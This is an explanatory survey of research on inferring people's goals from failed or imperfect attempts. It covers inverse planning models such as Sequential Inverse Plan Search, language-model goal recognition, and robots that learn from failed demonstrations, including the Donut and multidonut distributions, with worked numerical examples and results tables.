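*Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) applied inverse planning to videos of people demonstrating kitchen tasks for a robot. In one, a person moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The person may have wanted the box in storage or just been clearing a path for the bowl. The program compares the box's actual path with the shortest path for each purpose. On 96 videos, this comparison raised the rate of successful goal recognition by more than 20%. The program only had to decide which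 of the results in the video the person intended, but a video of a failed attempt doesn't show the intended result.

### Why a wasted key defeats the Boltzmann policy

In Baker and colleagues' mazes, a traveller who took a wrong turn could always walk back, but wasting a key leaves no route to the gem. The expected cost of reaching the gem is then infinite, and exp(−∞) is 0. If another action would have kept the gem within reach, a player who wants that gem has zero probability of wasting the key under the Boltzmann policy. The observer therefore rules out the true goal as soon as the player makes the mistake, just like the observer of the loop and prong who assumed that people never fail.

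Programmers often avoid infinite costs by using a discount, which makes a reward worth less the further away it is. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a gem worth 1 is worth about 0.35 from ten steps away and 0.12 from twenty, while a gem that the player can never reach is worth 0. The observer no longer rules out the true goal, but the mistake still makes that goal seem less likely. With β at 5, a player ten steps from the gem is about 5.7 times as likely to take an action that keeps it within reach as to take one that loses it. Once the gem is out of reach, every action is worth 0 and therefore equally probable, so the observer can learn nothing from the player's later movements about how much they wanted the gem.

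Lowering β makes the mistake less surprising, but it also makes every other action less informative. In effect, the observer can explain one bad decision only by assuming that the player acts almost at random.

### A player who plans a few steps ahead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues placed the error in the planning instead. In their 2020 model, a player does what they planned to do, but they can't think everything through and so may start on a plan that leads to a dead end. The simulated player works as follows:

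1. The player gets a goal from the prior, such as a one-in-three chance of each gem.
2. The player gets a search budget, which is the number of states they will consider before they stop thinking and act.
3. The player searches for a route until they find the goal or the budget runs out.
4. The player carries out the resulting plan, which may go only part of the way.
5. At the end of the plan, or if something unexpected happens, the player gets a new budget and plans again from there.

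The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution, as if the player had a 5% chance of losing patience after considering each state and stopped the second time this happened. With these settings, which the researchers used in most of their tests, the average budget is 38 states. Budgets of five or fewer come up about 4% of the time, and budgets over 100 about 3%, so the player rarely acts with almost no thought or plans very far ahead.

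The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard method for finding routes. For each state, A* adds the distance from the start to an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always continues from the state with the lowest total, f. The noisy version picks a state s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g) / γ), where γ controls the amount of noise. At the usual γ of 0.1, a state whose total is one step higher than another's is about 22,000 times less likely to come next. The noise therefore does little more than choose between states with equal totals, and most of the player's mistakes must come from elsewhere.

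Failed plans result from the search budget combined with the estimate of the remaining distance. In the maze, that estimate leaves out locked doors, so a spot just behind the first door looks promising because it is close to the blue gem, even if a second door blocks the way. A player with a large budget would discover this during the search, but a player with a small budget may run out first, settle for a plan that ends behind the first door, and use up the key.

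### Tracking many guesses at once

The observer sees a series of states, o₁ to oₜ, but not the player's goal or plans. The posterior for a goal g adds up the probability of every way in which a player with that goal could have produced the observations:

P(g | o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(g) × Σ Π P(oₖ₊₁ | sₖ₊₁) × P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ) × P(aₖ | sₖ, pₖ) × P(pₖ | sₖ, pₖ₋₁, g)

The sum (Σ) runs over all possible sequences of true states s, actions a and plans p, and the product (Π) runs over the time steps k. From left to right, the four factors inside the product describe errors in what the observer sees, the effect of each action, the choice of an action from the plan, and the making or extending of the plan. Apart from the prior, the goal appears only in the last factor. Actions are therefore evidence of a goal only through the plans that would lead to them, and a bad plan is evidence of a goal if people with that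 goal often make it.

There are too many possible plans to add up, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues estimate the sum with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, each consisting of a goal the player might have and the plans the player might have made so far.

1. The program draws a set of particles from the prior, for example 30 for each gem, and gives them equal weight.
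2. At each time step, it moves every particle forward. If a particle's plan still has steps left, the program just follows it. If not, it runs the noisy search to extend the plan.
3. It compares where each particle says the player should be with where the player is, and reduces the weight of particles that are wrong. The penalty is severe. Being one square off makes a particle's weight about 3,000 times smaller than if it had been right.
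4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the program replaces the collection with copies of the successful ones.
5. It then tries altering some particles, either by giving them a goal close to the player's current position or by replanning from around the point where their story went wrong. It keeps or rejects each change at random, using probabilities that keep the collection close to the true posterior.

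The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles with that goal. The method extends each plan only when the player gets that far, so it doesn't need a complete plan for any gem in advance. The alterations in the last step matter most when a plan fails. Without them, the program might have no particles left for the true goal by the time the player does something foolish on the way to it.

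### One failed run

In one run, the player wants the blue gem but uses up a key on the first door in front of it, without collecting two other required keys from the bottom of the maze. When the player picks up its first key, all three gems remain plausible goals. The player then walks past the door to the red gem. A player who wanted the red gem would very probably have opened that door, so the particles for that gem lose nearly all their weight.

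At step 19, the player ignores the two keys and turns toward the first door to the blue gem. Blue becomes the most probable goal, because many of the blue particles contain short plans that end behind this door and so predicted the turn. At step 21, the player unlocks the door and can no longer get the gem. The probability of blue stays high because the same particles also predicted this mistake.

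Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied two other methods to the same run. One was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour and here uses the Boltzmann policy with a discount. It rated red the most probable goal early on, and still did after the player had spent the key on the way to blue. This is partly because the discount makes nearby gems worth more. Under the policy, a player therefore heads more consistently for a near gem than a far one, so a few sensible steps towards several gems at once favour the nearest.

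The other method came from plan recognition, a branch of AI that identifies what someone is doing from part of a plan. For each goal, it adds the steps taken so far to the shortest remaining route, and lowers the goal's probability if the total is much longer than the best route from the start. The probability of the blue gem did not rise even when the player turned toward its door. Once the key was gone, the method went back to giving each gem a probability of one-third, including the red one, which it had earlier ruled out.

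In a second failed run, the player's mistake left only the yellow gem within reach. Plan recognition then gave yellow as the goal, confusing the result of the mistake with the player's intention. The inverse reinforcement learning method gave red. Sequential Inverse Plan Search correctly gave blue, slightly before the player made the irreversible move.

### Agreement with people, and accuracy

In a pilot study, people watched ten runs in the maze, six of which were inefficient or failed, and rated the three gems as possible goals every six steps. Across all ten runs, the particle method's probabilities correlated with people's average ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning. On a run where the player went back for a second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. People took this as a sign that the player wanted the blue gem. Inverse reinforcement learning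 continued to favour the yellow gem because its Boltzmann policy allows a player to undo a step at random.

The pilot was very small, with eight subjects according to the main paper and five according to the supplement. The correlations also include four runs in which nothing went wrong, so they do not measure agreement on failures alone.

The researchers tested accuracy on four puzzles. In Taxi, a driver has to take a passenger to one of three places. In Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, someone carries out one of 20 combinations of attacks on computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, three-quarters of the way through runs by simulated players who planned imperfectly.

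| Puzzle | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Inverse reinforcement learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, given the test runs in advance | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Block Words | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Intrusion Detection | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Inverse reinforcement learning has to estimate the value of every state before it starts. This is feasible in Taxi, which has 125 states, but not in Intrusion Detection, which has around 10³⁰. The method did no better than guessing in Intrusion Detection. The version in the third column concentrated on states from the test runs, which would be impossible in practice.

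Plan recognition was the most accurate in all four puzzles, although the simulated players were built on the particle method's assumptions. It was also slow, averaging 330 seconds per step in Intrusion Detection, compared with 27 for the particle method. A top-ranked goal can also be very uncertain. Halfway through the Taxi runs, plan recognition always ranked the right goal first, but gave it an average probability of just 0.35, with three goals possible.

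These figures provide little evidence about failed plans. Most of the four puzzles do not allow irreversible mistakes, and the researchers left out the step that alters particles, which they say the particle method needs for failed plans. Evidence that the method can handle failures comes mainly from the individual runs and the pilot study.

Real people don't plan like the simulated player, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on runs by players that didn't fit its assumptions. In Doors, Keys & Gems, it ranked the true goal first in 73% of runs by players that fit the assumptions, 58% of runs by players that followed a Boltzmann policy and 80% of runs by perfect planners. In Block Words, the figures were 87%, 82% and 80%, respectively.

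Wrong assumptions about the planner did not always reduce the program's accuracy. In the maze, accuracy rose to 90% when players used a better estimate of distance than the program assumed. It fell to 53% when they gave up searching much sooner than assumed, partly because such players behave so erratically that any observer would struggle to infer their goals. With runs by five human volunteers, accuracy was 79% in the maze and 73% in Block Words. The supplement describes recording a volunteer's actions once they had reached the goal, so these runs probably include few failures, if any.

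### Slips and confusions

In 2021, Alanqary and colleagues added mistaken actions and mistaken goals to the model, because a limited search budget can't explain a dropped block or a misspelled word.

Mistaken plans are modeled as before. For mistaken actions, the simulated player has a small chance at each step of taking a random action instead of the planned one. For mistaken goals, the player has a chance at each step of swapping the goal for a similar one, such as the same letters in a different order, and a chance of later swapping it back. The observer tries to infer the original goal. The best-fitting settings for Block Words had a 5% chance of a random action and a 20% chance of a goal swap.

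In the first experiment, 20 Americans recruited online watched 16 runs of Doors, Keys & Gems and, at several points, chose the gem or gems most likely to be the goal. The researchers analysed data from 18 participants. Mistaken goals seemed implausible with only three gems, so the model for this puzzle included only mistaken plans and actions. The correlation between its probabilities and people's average choices was 0.87.

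One run repeated the wasted-key problem with the red gem as the true goal. People recognised this as soon as the player unlocked the first door to it, although they could see that the player would not be able to get the gem. The model did the same. A model with the Boltzmann policy instead lowered the probability of red at that moment and raised that of yellow, the only gem the player could still reach without a key.

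The Boltzmann model fit best in this puzzle with a β of 0.125. At that setting, an action that adds a step to the route is still 88% as probable as the best one. The model could match people's judgements of failed runs only by assuming that the player chose actions almost at random.

In the second experiment, 32 people watched runs of Block Words with a list of five possible words. The analysis used data from 27 of them. The full model's correlation with people's choices was 0.86. When a player stacked "paer", people inferred that the intended word was "pear", and they still thought so when the player took the blocks apart. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves to spell from "paer" than "pear" does.

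Simpler models sometimes matched people slightly better than the full model did. In the maze, this was true of models that allowed only for slips of action on runs that contained only slips, but those models did much worse on runs with bad plans. In Block Words, simpler models did slightly better on runs with mistaken plans and on runs with mistaken actions. Even the Boltzmann model did well on the mistaken plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this is because those mistakes took only one or two moves to undo, so they looked much like slips. A more detailed error model seems to help most when a mistake is large or permanent.

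People may be able to infer a goal from a mistaken plan without noticing the mistake. After the last two runs, Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the player had made a mistake and, if so, what it was. Participants never reported a mistake when there was none. They detected 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% in Block Words, but correctly identified the mistaken actions in Block Words only 20% of the time. They were still good at inferring the goals.

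Both the 2020 and 2021 models make the observer's task easier by assuming that it has a short list of goals that includes the right one, and that the player and observer agree on how the world works. A player who wrongly believed that keys are reusable might also use one on the first door, but the models would treat this as a failure to plan ahead. They could still identify the right gem, though an assistant that relied on them might advise the player to plan ahead when the player only needed to be told that keys can't be reused. The programmers also supplied the list of possible errors, since errors and goals can't be distinguished from behaviour alone.

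### Goals that nobody listed

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removed the short list of goals from Block Words. A player could be spelling any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which gave between 145 and 807 possibilities. Running inverse planning on all of them takes computation proportional to the number of goals, and people don't seem to consider hundreds of words.

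The 2024 model instead starts from the letters already stacked. An n-gram model, which is a table of how often letters follow one another, generates words that contain those letters, and inverse planning then removes words that don't fit the player's moves. If a player puts "i" on top of "nk", "pink" becomes a candidate. If the player then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" still fits the stacked letters, but the move makes no sense for someone who needs the "p", so inverse planning removes the word.

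One hundred people typed their guesses as they watched. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap between their guesses and the model's was 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many guesses the model kept, and was highest when it kept two. The overlap was 0.31 when the model considered every word and 0.30 to 0.32 when it used suggestions without filtering them. Two halves of the human group overlapped at 0.44, so the model accounted for a good part of what people had in common, but not all of it. People were also slower than the model to drop a word after a misleading start.

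A longer list of possible words makes failures harder to interpret. With five words, a block in the wrong place is probably a mistake, because it seldom helps spell any of the other four. With 800, it will often be a good move toward another word. The filter that removes "pink" would do so even if the player wanted to spell "pink" and had picked up the wrong block. This version has no separate account of misspellings or dropped blocks, and the researchers did not design any of its test runs around them.

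### Language models as proposers and judges

A letter table can suggest words but not everyday goals, such as a person's reason for opening a fridge. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and their colleagues planned to use large language models to suggest such goals, and several groups have since combined these models with inverse planning.

The language model can do different parts of the calculation. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model generates hypotheses about what someone prefers and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. The program updates the probability of each hypothesis when the person acts. The system in *AutoToM* (2025) also does this for other hidden facts, such as what the person believes or has seen. It discards unlikely hypotheses and combines the rest using Bayes' rule. This could relax the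 assumption that the player and observer share a model of the world, since a mistaken belief about keys can be one of the hypotheses.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) trains a small language model to estimate the likelihood of an action given a person's goal and belief, then uses it to steer a much larger model that lacks this training. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) extends inference through planning to robots that learn tasks from a few demonstrations.

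With these systems, programmers don't have to write out every goal by hand, but they can no longer inspect part of the error model directly. In the 2020 program, anyone can look up the search budget and work out how often a player would waste a key. When a language model supplies the probability of an action, the allowance for mistakes depends on what the model learned from text, and testing it on failures may be the only way to find out what that allowance is.

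A language model can also infer the goal by itself, without explicit inverse planning. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models the rules of a puzzle, its starting state, a list of possible goals and some of a player's actions, and asked the models to score each goal. They compared the results with those of a conventional program that counts landmarks, which are actions that any plan for a goal must include. It favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already completed.

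When the models were given every action in the plan, the landmark program included the true goal in its answer 98.8% of the time. The figure was 96.9% for GPT-OSS, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published; 78.5% for GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model; 44.8% for the older GPT-4o; and 24.5% for Qwen 3.5, a small model from Alibaba.

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place, so a system could score higher by naming more goals. With only a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS named an average of 4.9 goals and scored 67.3%, while the landmark program named an average of 1.3 and scored 44.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed between a tenth of the actions and all of them. Gusmão and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge of which goals are plausible and did not combine the evidence as it accumulated.

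All the players in this test had plans that worked, so the test doesn't show how language models respond to a wasted key. The landmark program might handle one quite well. Anyone who wants the blue gem has to open its first door, so opening that door counts toward blue even if the player has no key for the next one. But the count would be the same if the player still had a key, so it wouldn't show that the plan had failed.

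## A robot taught only by failed demonstrations

Daniel Grollman and Aude Billard, roboticists at the Swiss university EPFL, built a robot that starts from people's failed attempts at a task and tries variations on them until one works. Inverse planning picks a goal from a list, but this robot has no list and never infers a goal. They introduced the method in *Donut as I do* (2011) and extended it in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012).

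In learning from demonstration, a robot builds its behaviour from a person's examples, and usually that person does the task well. Grollman and Billard point out that for hard tasks, researchers often pay an expert or practise until they succeed, and throw the failed attempts away. A robot that could use those attempts could learn to do things its teacher can't.

A shorter paper, *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), cites Meltzoff's toddlers as an inspiration. The parallel is loose, because the toddlers could see the objects and usually completed the act without trial and error, while the robot knows only the position and speed of its own joint and has to rely on trial and error. In EPFL's press release, *When robots learn from our mistakes* (2011), Billard says that children watch other people's mistakes and learn not to reproduce them. This account of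 children learning what to avoid fits experiments using a tube with a trap better than it fits Meltzoff's results.

### Two tasks and three uses of failure

In one task, a square foam block sits at the edge of a table with one side sticking out. The robot has to hit that side from below so that the block flips up and stands on end. It can't lift the block into place because its hand loses contact on the way. The block falls back if the robot hits it too softly and topples over if the robot hits it too hard. In the other task, the robot pushes a catapult to launch a small ball into a basket on the opposite wall.

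Both tasks use a single joint, and success depends on moving it at the right speed at the right moment. Members of the laboratory took hold of the arm and moved it through each task. The robot learned from two of their failed tries at a time, and used them in three ways:

- It avoids repeating a failed movement.
- It searches near the failed movements, because they show roughly what the person thought would work.
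- It searches more widely where the tries disagree.

Only the first of these is an avoidance reading. The others depend on two assumptions that Grollman and Billard state, that the person is attempting the task and tries to correct each failure. A part of the movement is probably right if both tries have the same speed there. If the speeds differ, the person was probably unsure about that part and was changing it. The failures are therefore evidence of what the person was aiming for, as in the goal reading, but the robot uses that evidence only to decide where to search.

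These assumptions can mislead the robot. If someone makes the same mistake twice, the two attempts agree, so the robot would tend to copy the mistake. The observer of the loop and prong had a similar problem when the misses shared a cause.

### The Donut distribution

The robot's controller is a rule that gives a velocity for each joint angle. To learn this rule from successful demonstrations, a program can fit a set of bell curves (Gaussians) to the recorded angles and velocities, then use the average velocity at each angle. Averaging makes sense if the demonstrations scatter around a successful movement, but failed ones may all lie to one side of it.

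Grollman and Billard replaced each bell curve with what they call a Donut distribution, which has a dip in the middle. It is the difference between two Gaussians with the same centre:

D(x) = γ × N(x; μ, σ²/r₁²) − (γ − 1) × N(x; μ, σ²/r₂²)

Here N(x; μ, v) is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the demonstrated velocities. The ratios r₁ and r₂ set the widths of the two curves, and a smaller ratio makes a wider curve. The robot uses γ = 2, so the Donut is twice a wide curve minus a narrow one.

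At maximum exploration, the density should be zero at the failed velocity and highest at a chosen distance from it, here three standard deviations. In one dimension, these two conditions fix both ratios:

1. The height of a Gaussian at its centre is proportional to its ratio, so a density of zero there requires 2r₁ − r₂ = 0, or r₂ = 2r₁.
2. Setting the slope of D to zero away from the centre then gives peaks at a distance of √(2 ln 4 / 3r₁²) standard deviations.
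3. For that distance to be 3, r₁² must be 2 ln 4 / 27, or about 0.103. This makes r₁ about 0.32 and r₂ about 0.64.

The table compares the result with an ordinary Gaussian, taking σ as 1.

| Distance from the failed velocity | Density, ordinary Gaussian | Density, Donut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.103 |

If people moved the joint at an average speed of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the robot would be most likely to try 7 or 13. The Donut gives no reason to prefer either. The robot begins each try by picking a random velocity and adjusting it until it reaches a nearby peak in probability. At every later step, it starts this search from the velocity it has just used, which keeps the movement smooth.

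The robot does not explore this much everywhere. An exploration setting, ε, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on V, the variance of the velocities at that point in the movement:

ε = 1 − 1/(1 + V)

Where the attempts agree, V and ε are close to 0, and the Donut is close to an ordinary Gaussian centred on what the person did. At V = 1, ε is 0.5, the peaks are about one standard deviation from the centre, and repeating the person's velocity is half as likely as under the ordinary Gaussian. As V grows, the Donut approaches the one in the table.

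When a try fails, the robot adds its own movement to the data, refits the curves and tries again.

### How many tries it took

The robot received no score for its attempts. It needed an average of 4.2 tries to stand the block up, across 10 pairs of failed demonstrations, and 6.7 tries to get the ball into the basket, across three pairs.

Grollman and Billard also tested a version with a reward, to compare it with an existing method called PoWER. PoWER chooses the settings for the next try by averaging those of earlier tries, giving more weight to those with higher rewards, and adding random noise. Both methods started from the same failures. The table shows the average number of tries to success, with the standard deviation.

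| | Block | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, with reward | 4.30 ± 0.48 | 7.67 ± 0.58 |
| PoWER, with reward | 4.60 ± 2.17 | 11.00 ± 5.29 |
| People | 5.2 ± 3.11 | 3.50 ± 1.73 |

The two methods had similar averages on the block, but the Donut's results varied much less. Grollman and Billard attribute this to the Donut exploring mainly the parts of the movement where the person's attempts differed, while PoWER varies every part equally. People needed more attempts than the robot with the block and fewer with the basket, though the robot's count leaves out the two failed human attempts it started from.

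The reward did not make the Donut any faster. The experiments did not include a robot that searched without human demonstrations, so they don't measure how much the failed demonstrations helped. Grollman and Billard argue that random movements would be unlikely to succeed, because both tasks need accurate speeds at particular moments.

### How the robot knows it has succeeded

In the version without a reward, the robot cannot detect success itself. A person watches and stops it when the block stands up or the ball goes in. If the person lets it continue, the robot can infer only that its last try failed.

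If the person had wanted the block to topple over and had failed with the same two movements, the robot would build the same Donuts and start the same search, because its model of the failures doesn't include the block. The person would stop the search at a different moment. A correction to Evan Ackerman's *IEEE Spectrum* article, *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures*, states that the robot can't yet infer a person's overall goal.

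In the version with a reward, the researchers wrote the goal into a formula. Cameras measured how close the block came to upright or, if it fell over the other side, how fast it was turning as it passed upright. For the basket, they measured how far above or below the rim the ball hit the wall. The robot had a score for every try, but the definition of success came from the researchers, not from the failed demonstrations.

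### Four settings and a bell curve with holes

The Donut method works less well when the robot has to control more than one thing. With two joints, the arm soon reaches positions that nobody demonstrated, where the model's velocities are not very meaningful. Two Donuts close together can also fill in each other's dips, which makes the robot more likely to repeat a known failure.

For harder tasks, Grollman and Billard therefore stopped modelling velocities and modelled the settings of a whole attempt, such as the speed and angle of a golf shot. Their multidonut distribution is one broad Gaussian with a hole at each failure:

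P(x) = (1/Z) × N(x; μ₀, Σ₀) × Π [1 − exp(−½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ))]

The Gaussian N keeps the search near the human attempts. The product (Π) has one factor for each failure μₖ. Each factor is 0 at its failure and rises toward 1 with distance, at a rate set by the hole's width, Σₖ. Z makes the total probability 1. To pick its next attempt, the program draws settings from the Gaussian and accepts them with a probability equal to the product, so it usually rejects settings close to a known failure.

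Six people provided failures by playing simulated minigolf, which had up to four settings, or by searching an abstract space for a single correct point, using colours as feedback. All the methods did about equally well when many settings worked. The next table shows results from one of the harder tests, which had only one correct point. Each column gives the average number of further attempts the program needed after starting from one person's failures, with the number of failures in brackets.

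| Search method | S (7) | G (8) | M (18) | K (33) | J (29) | D (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, no holes | 3,356 | 13,000 | 1,061 | 446 | 60 | 147 |
| Equal holes | 6,547 | 274,418 | 759 | 135 | 59 | 80 |
| Gaussian centred on the last attempt | 335 | 64,756 | 420 | 51 | 198 | 45 |
| Smaller or larger holes by recency | 4,331 | 176,828 | 597 | 187 | 56 | 83 |

Searching around the person's last failure, with no holes, was the best method overall and came first for four of the six people. Adding equal holes to the plain Gaussian helped with four people's failures, though hardly at all with J's, and made the search about twice as long for S and 21 times as long for G.

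These results favour a very reduced form of the goal reading. Searching around the last attempt assumes that people improve, so that their last attempt is the best available evidence of where success lies. Under the avoidance reading, that spot would be one of the least promising places to look. For G and J, searching there did worse than the plain Gaussian, perhaps because their last attempts were no closer to the correct point than their earlier ones.

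The people also knew more than the program. They saw colours after each attempt, so their last attempt reflected all that feedback, while the program received none. Grollman and Billard point out that without that feedback, a cluster of human attempts is ambiguous. The person may have thought success was close, in which case the robot should make more attempts there, or may have searched the area thoroughly and ruled it out, in which case it should make fewer. They suggest that even a simple "better" or "worse" from a person after each robot attempt might resolve the ambiguity.

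### Landing at 8, 9 and 9.5

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows what each reading contributes. Someone throws a ball three times at a mark 10 metres away, and it lands at 8, 9 and then 9.5 metres. A robot has the landing distances but not the location of the mark. It can throw the ball to any chosen distance, and someone will stop the robot once a throw lands within 10 centimetres of the mark.

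As with the loop, if the robot treats the failed attempts only as actions to avoid, it rules out just the three misses, so it also has to assume that the person was nearly right.

The three throws have a mean of 8.83 metres and a standard deviation of 0.62 metres. The table shows how well the robot does if it draws its throws from a Gaussian with that standard deviation, with or without a hole in the distribution at each failure. Each hole has a standard deviation of 0.25 metres.

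| Centre of the search | Holes | Chance of success per throw | Average throws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three throws | no | 2.2% | 45 |
| Mean of the three throws | yes | 5.8% | 17 |
| Last throw | no | 9.3% | 11 |
| Last throw | yes | 19% | 5 |

The holes help here because the mark lies outside the range of the throws. If the mark were at 9.25 metres, between two misses, holes around the mean would roughly halve the chance of hitting it. Moving the centre to the last throw helps more than the holes, and the two work well together.

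An observer with a more specific error model could do better still. The throws got longer by 1 metre and then by half a metre. If the person halves the remaining error each time, the throws are converging on 10 metres, and the robot can aim there at once. This inference depends on the order of the throws. It would not work if they came in the order 9.5, 8, 9, although the mean and the holes would be the same.

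Under the original rule for ε, how widely the robot explores depends partly on the choice of units, because the rule compares the variance with the number 1. In metres, the variance of these throws is 0.39, so ε is 0.28 and a single Donut peaks at about 8.5 and 9.2 metres. In tenths of a metre, the variance is 39, so ε rises to 0.97 and the peaks move out to about 7.1 and 10.6 metres.

### Ping-pong on a robot that wears out

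Rai, de Chambrier and Billard (2013), in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, tested the multidonut on a game in which the correct action changes. A small humanoid robot hits a catapult with one arm to launch a ping-pong ball, then tries to hit the ball with a racket held in the other. Thirteen people controlled the robot with a joypad and succeeded in 53 of 266 tries.

The robot's motors accumulated errors as it played. When the researchers repeated eight different settings seven times each, no setting succeeded after the fourth repetition. Copying a successful demonstration was therefore a poor long-term strategy.

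The racket could meet the ball in only one position, so the program searched over the launch speed and the delay before the swing. For most of this work, the researchers replaced the robot with a Gaussian fitted to people's earlier successes and counted an attempt as successful if it was close enough to the centre. The distance from the centre also set the size of each hole, so the method for learning from failures depended on data from successes. After ten successes, the program succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, but by then, as Rai and colleagues say, it had almost duplicated the Gaussian used to score it.

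The search started from either five human attempts or five random ones. The two worked about equally well when only the delay varied, but the human attempts were clearly better when speed varied too, as expected if human failures narrow down a large space more than a small one. People reached their first success sooner than the program, but the program was more consistent afterwards.

Rai and colleagues then ran the trained program on the physical robot, varying only the delay. It succeeded five to eight times in ten tries. Whenever a setting stopped working, the program put a small hole there and moved to a neighbouring setting. It averaged six successes in ten whether it had started from human or random attempts, so the human failures gave it no advantage at this stage. Avoiding its own recent failures did help, which makes sense when the goal is fixed but the way to reach it keeps changing.

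### Failures beside successes

Most other systems that learn from failures also learn from successes. Hertel and Ahmadzadeh (2021), in *Learning from Successful and Failed Demonstrations via Optimization*, object that the Donut method treats every failure as a close attempt, though some may not be. In their method, a person labels each demonstration, and the robot looks for a path that stays close to the successes and far from the failures. It can work from failures alone, but the person can also specify points that the path must pass through, such as its endpoint.

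In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2019) used failed demonstrations to learn a reward function. People used virtual-reality controllers to move a simulated robot's gripper and try to pick up a box-shaped object or a mug. A physics engine tested whether each grasp was stable, giving 87 successes and 33 failures for the box, and 76 successes and 44 failures for the mug.

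The program scores each possible reward function r by how well it explains all the demonstrations together:

P(r | demonstrations) ∝ exp(α × ΣQ + β × ΔU) × P(r)

The sum ΣQ is high if people's actions were good according to r. The other term, ΔU, measures how closely the robot's choices under r match people's choices in the successful grasps, minus how closely they match in the failed ones. The numbers α and β weight the two terms.

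The ΔU term treats failures as examples to avoid, penalising a robot whose behaviour resembles them. But ΣQ includes both failed and successful grasps, so the program also treats people as acting sensibly even when they failed. Xie and colleagues observed that failed grasps followed much the same path as successful ones and usually went wrong in the last few steps, so penalising everything in a failed grasp would also penalise a good approach to the mug.

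With two successes for every failure, an improved version of the method had an error of 0.72% for the box and 2.44% for the mug. The same kind of Bayesian learning from successes alone had errors of 7.15% and 8.42%. The best results of any success-only method were 3.65% and 5.77%. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the improved version's errors rose to 0.90% and 3.95%.

These errors compare the robot's rewards with those of people who succeeded, both calculated with a formula the researchers built from the successful grasps. They don't measure how often the robot dropped mugs. The robot also didn't have to infer the goal from the failures, because the physics engine had already marked which grasps worked.

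### Robot learning in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems usually get the goal from a written instruction or a large pretrained model. Many also learn from the robot's own failed attempts instead of a person's. Their designers more often ask which parts of a failed attempt are worth keeping than what the attempt was meant to achieve.

Adding failures to ordinary imitation still does very little. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, trained a simulated arm to lift a cube. It succeeded 71.0% of the time when trained on 50 successful demonstrations, and 71.6% when 50 failures were added. They then gave each demonstration its own small code and trained the network to attend to its inputs differently for successes and failures. When the arm starts a new task, it uses the code of a successful demonstration that began from a similar scene. This raised the success rate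 to 77.8%, compared with 74.2% when the same network learned from successes alone.

The ten failures most similar to the successes worked about as well as all 50, with a rate of 79.4%. With the ten least similar, the rate was 71.8%. Rates varied by several points between training runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between these two groups supports the old assumption that failures are most useful when they come close to succeeding.

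A near miss still doesn't contain the movement that would have worked. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for that movement using models trained on videos of people handling objects and then adapted to the robot. Their program matches a moment in one of the robot's failed runs to a similar moment in a successful run, which it uses to generate several alternative actions. One model predicts the result of each action, and another scores how close that result is to success. The highest-scoring action becomes a training example. Average success on seven real tasks was 81%, compared with 40% for a robot that only imitated the initial demonstrations.

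Other researchers still use failures mainly as examples of what to avoid. *Failing Forward* (2026) describes robots that use their failed runs as negative guidance when they generate new actions. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation, criticises methods that steer away from every step of a failed run, because much of the run may have been correct. Its method is designed to find the point where the run departed from a successful strategy.

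*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) returns to Grollman and Billard's problem of tasks that people can describe but can't demonstrate. Operators controlling two robot arms almost always failed to move a plate of tomatoes without spilling them, stand a marker on its end or pour wine into a glass. A coding program read a description of each task and wrote rules that limited the operator's commands, such as keeping both sides of the plate level. It revised the rules after watching the attempts. For example, when nine out of ten markers stood up but fell as the gripper let go, it added a slow release.

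Operators succeeded in 0% to 10% of tries without the rules and in 70% to 90% with the best version. Treating failures as examples of what to avoid works well here, but it depends on a goal that comes from the written description. Song and colleagues also trained robots on the resulting data. With the rules still active, robots that learned from both failures and successes did better on all three tasks (70%, 60% and 60%) than robots that learned from successes alone (60%, 50% and 40%). Each figure comes from only ten trials, and the datasets that included failures contained more demonstrations.

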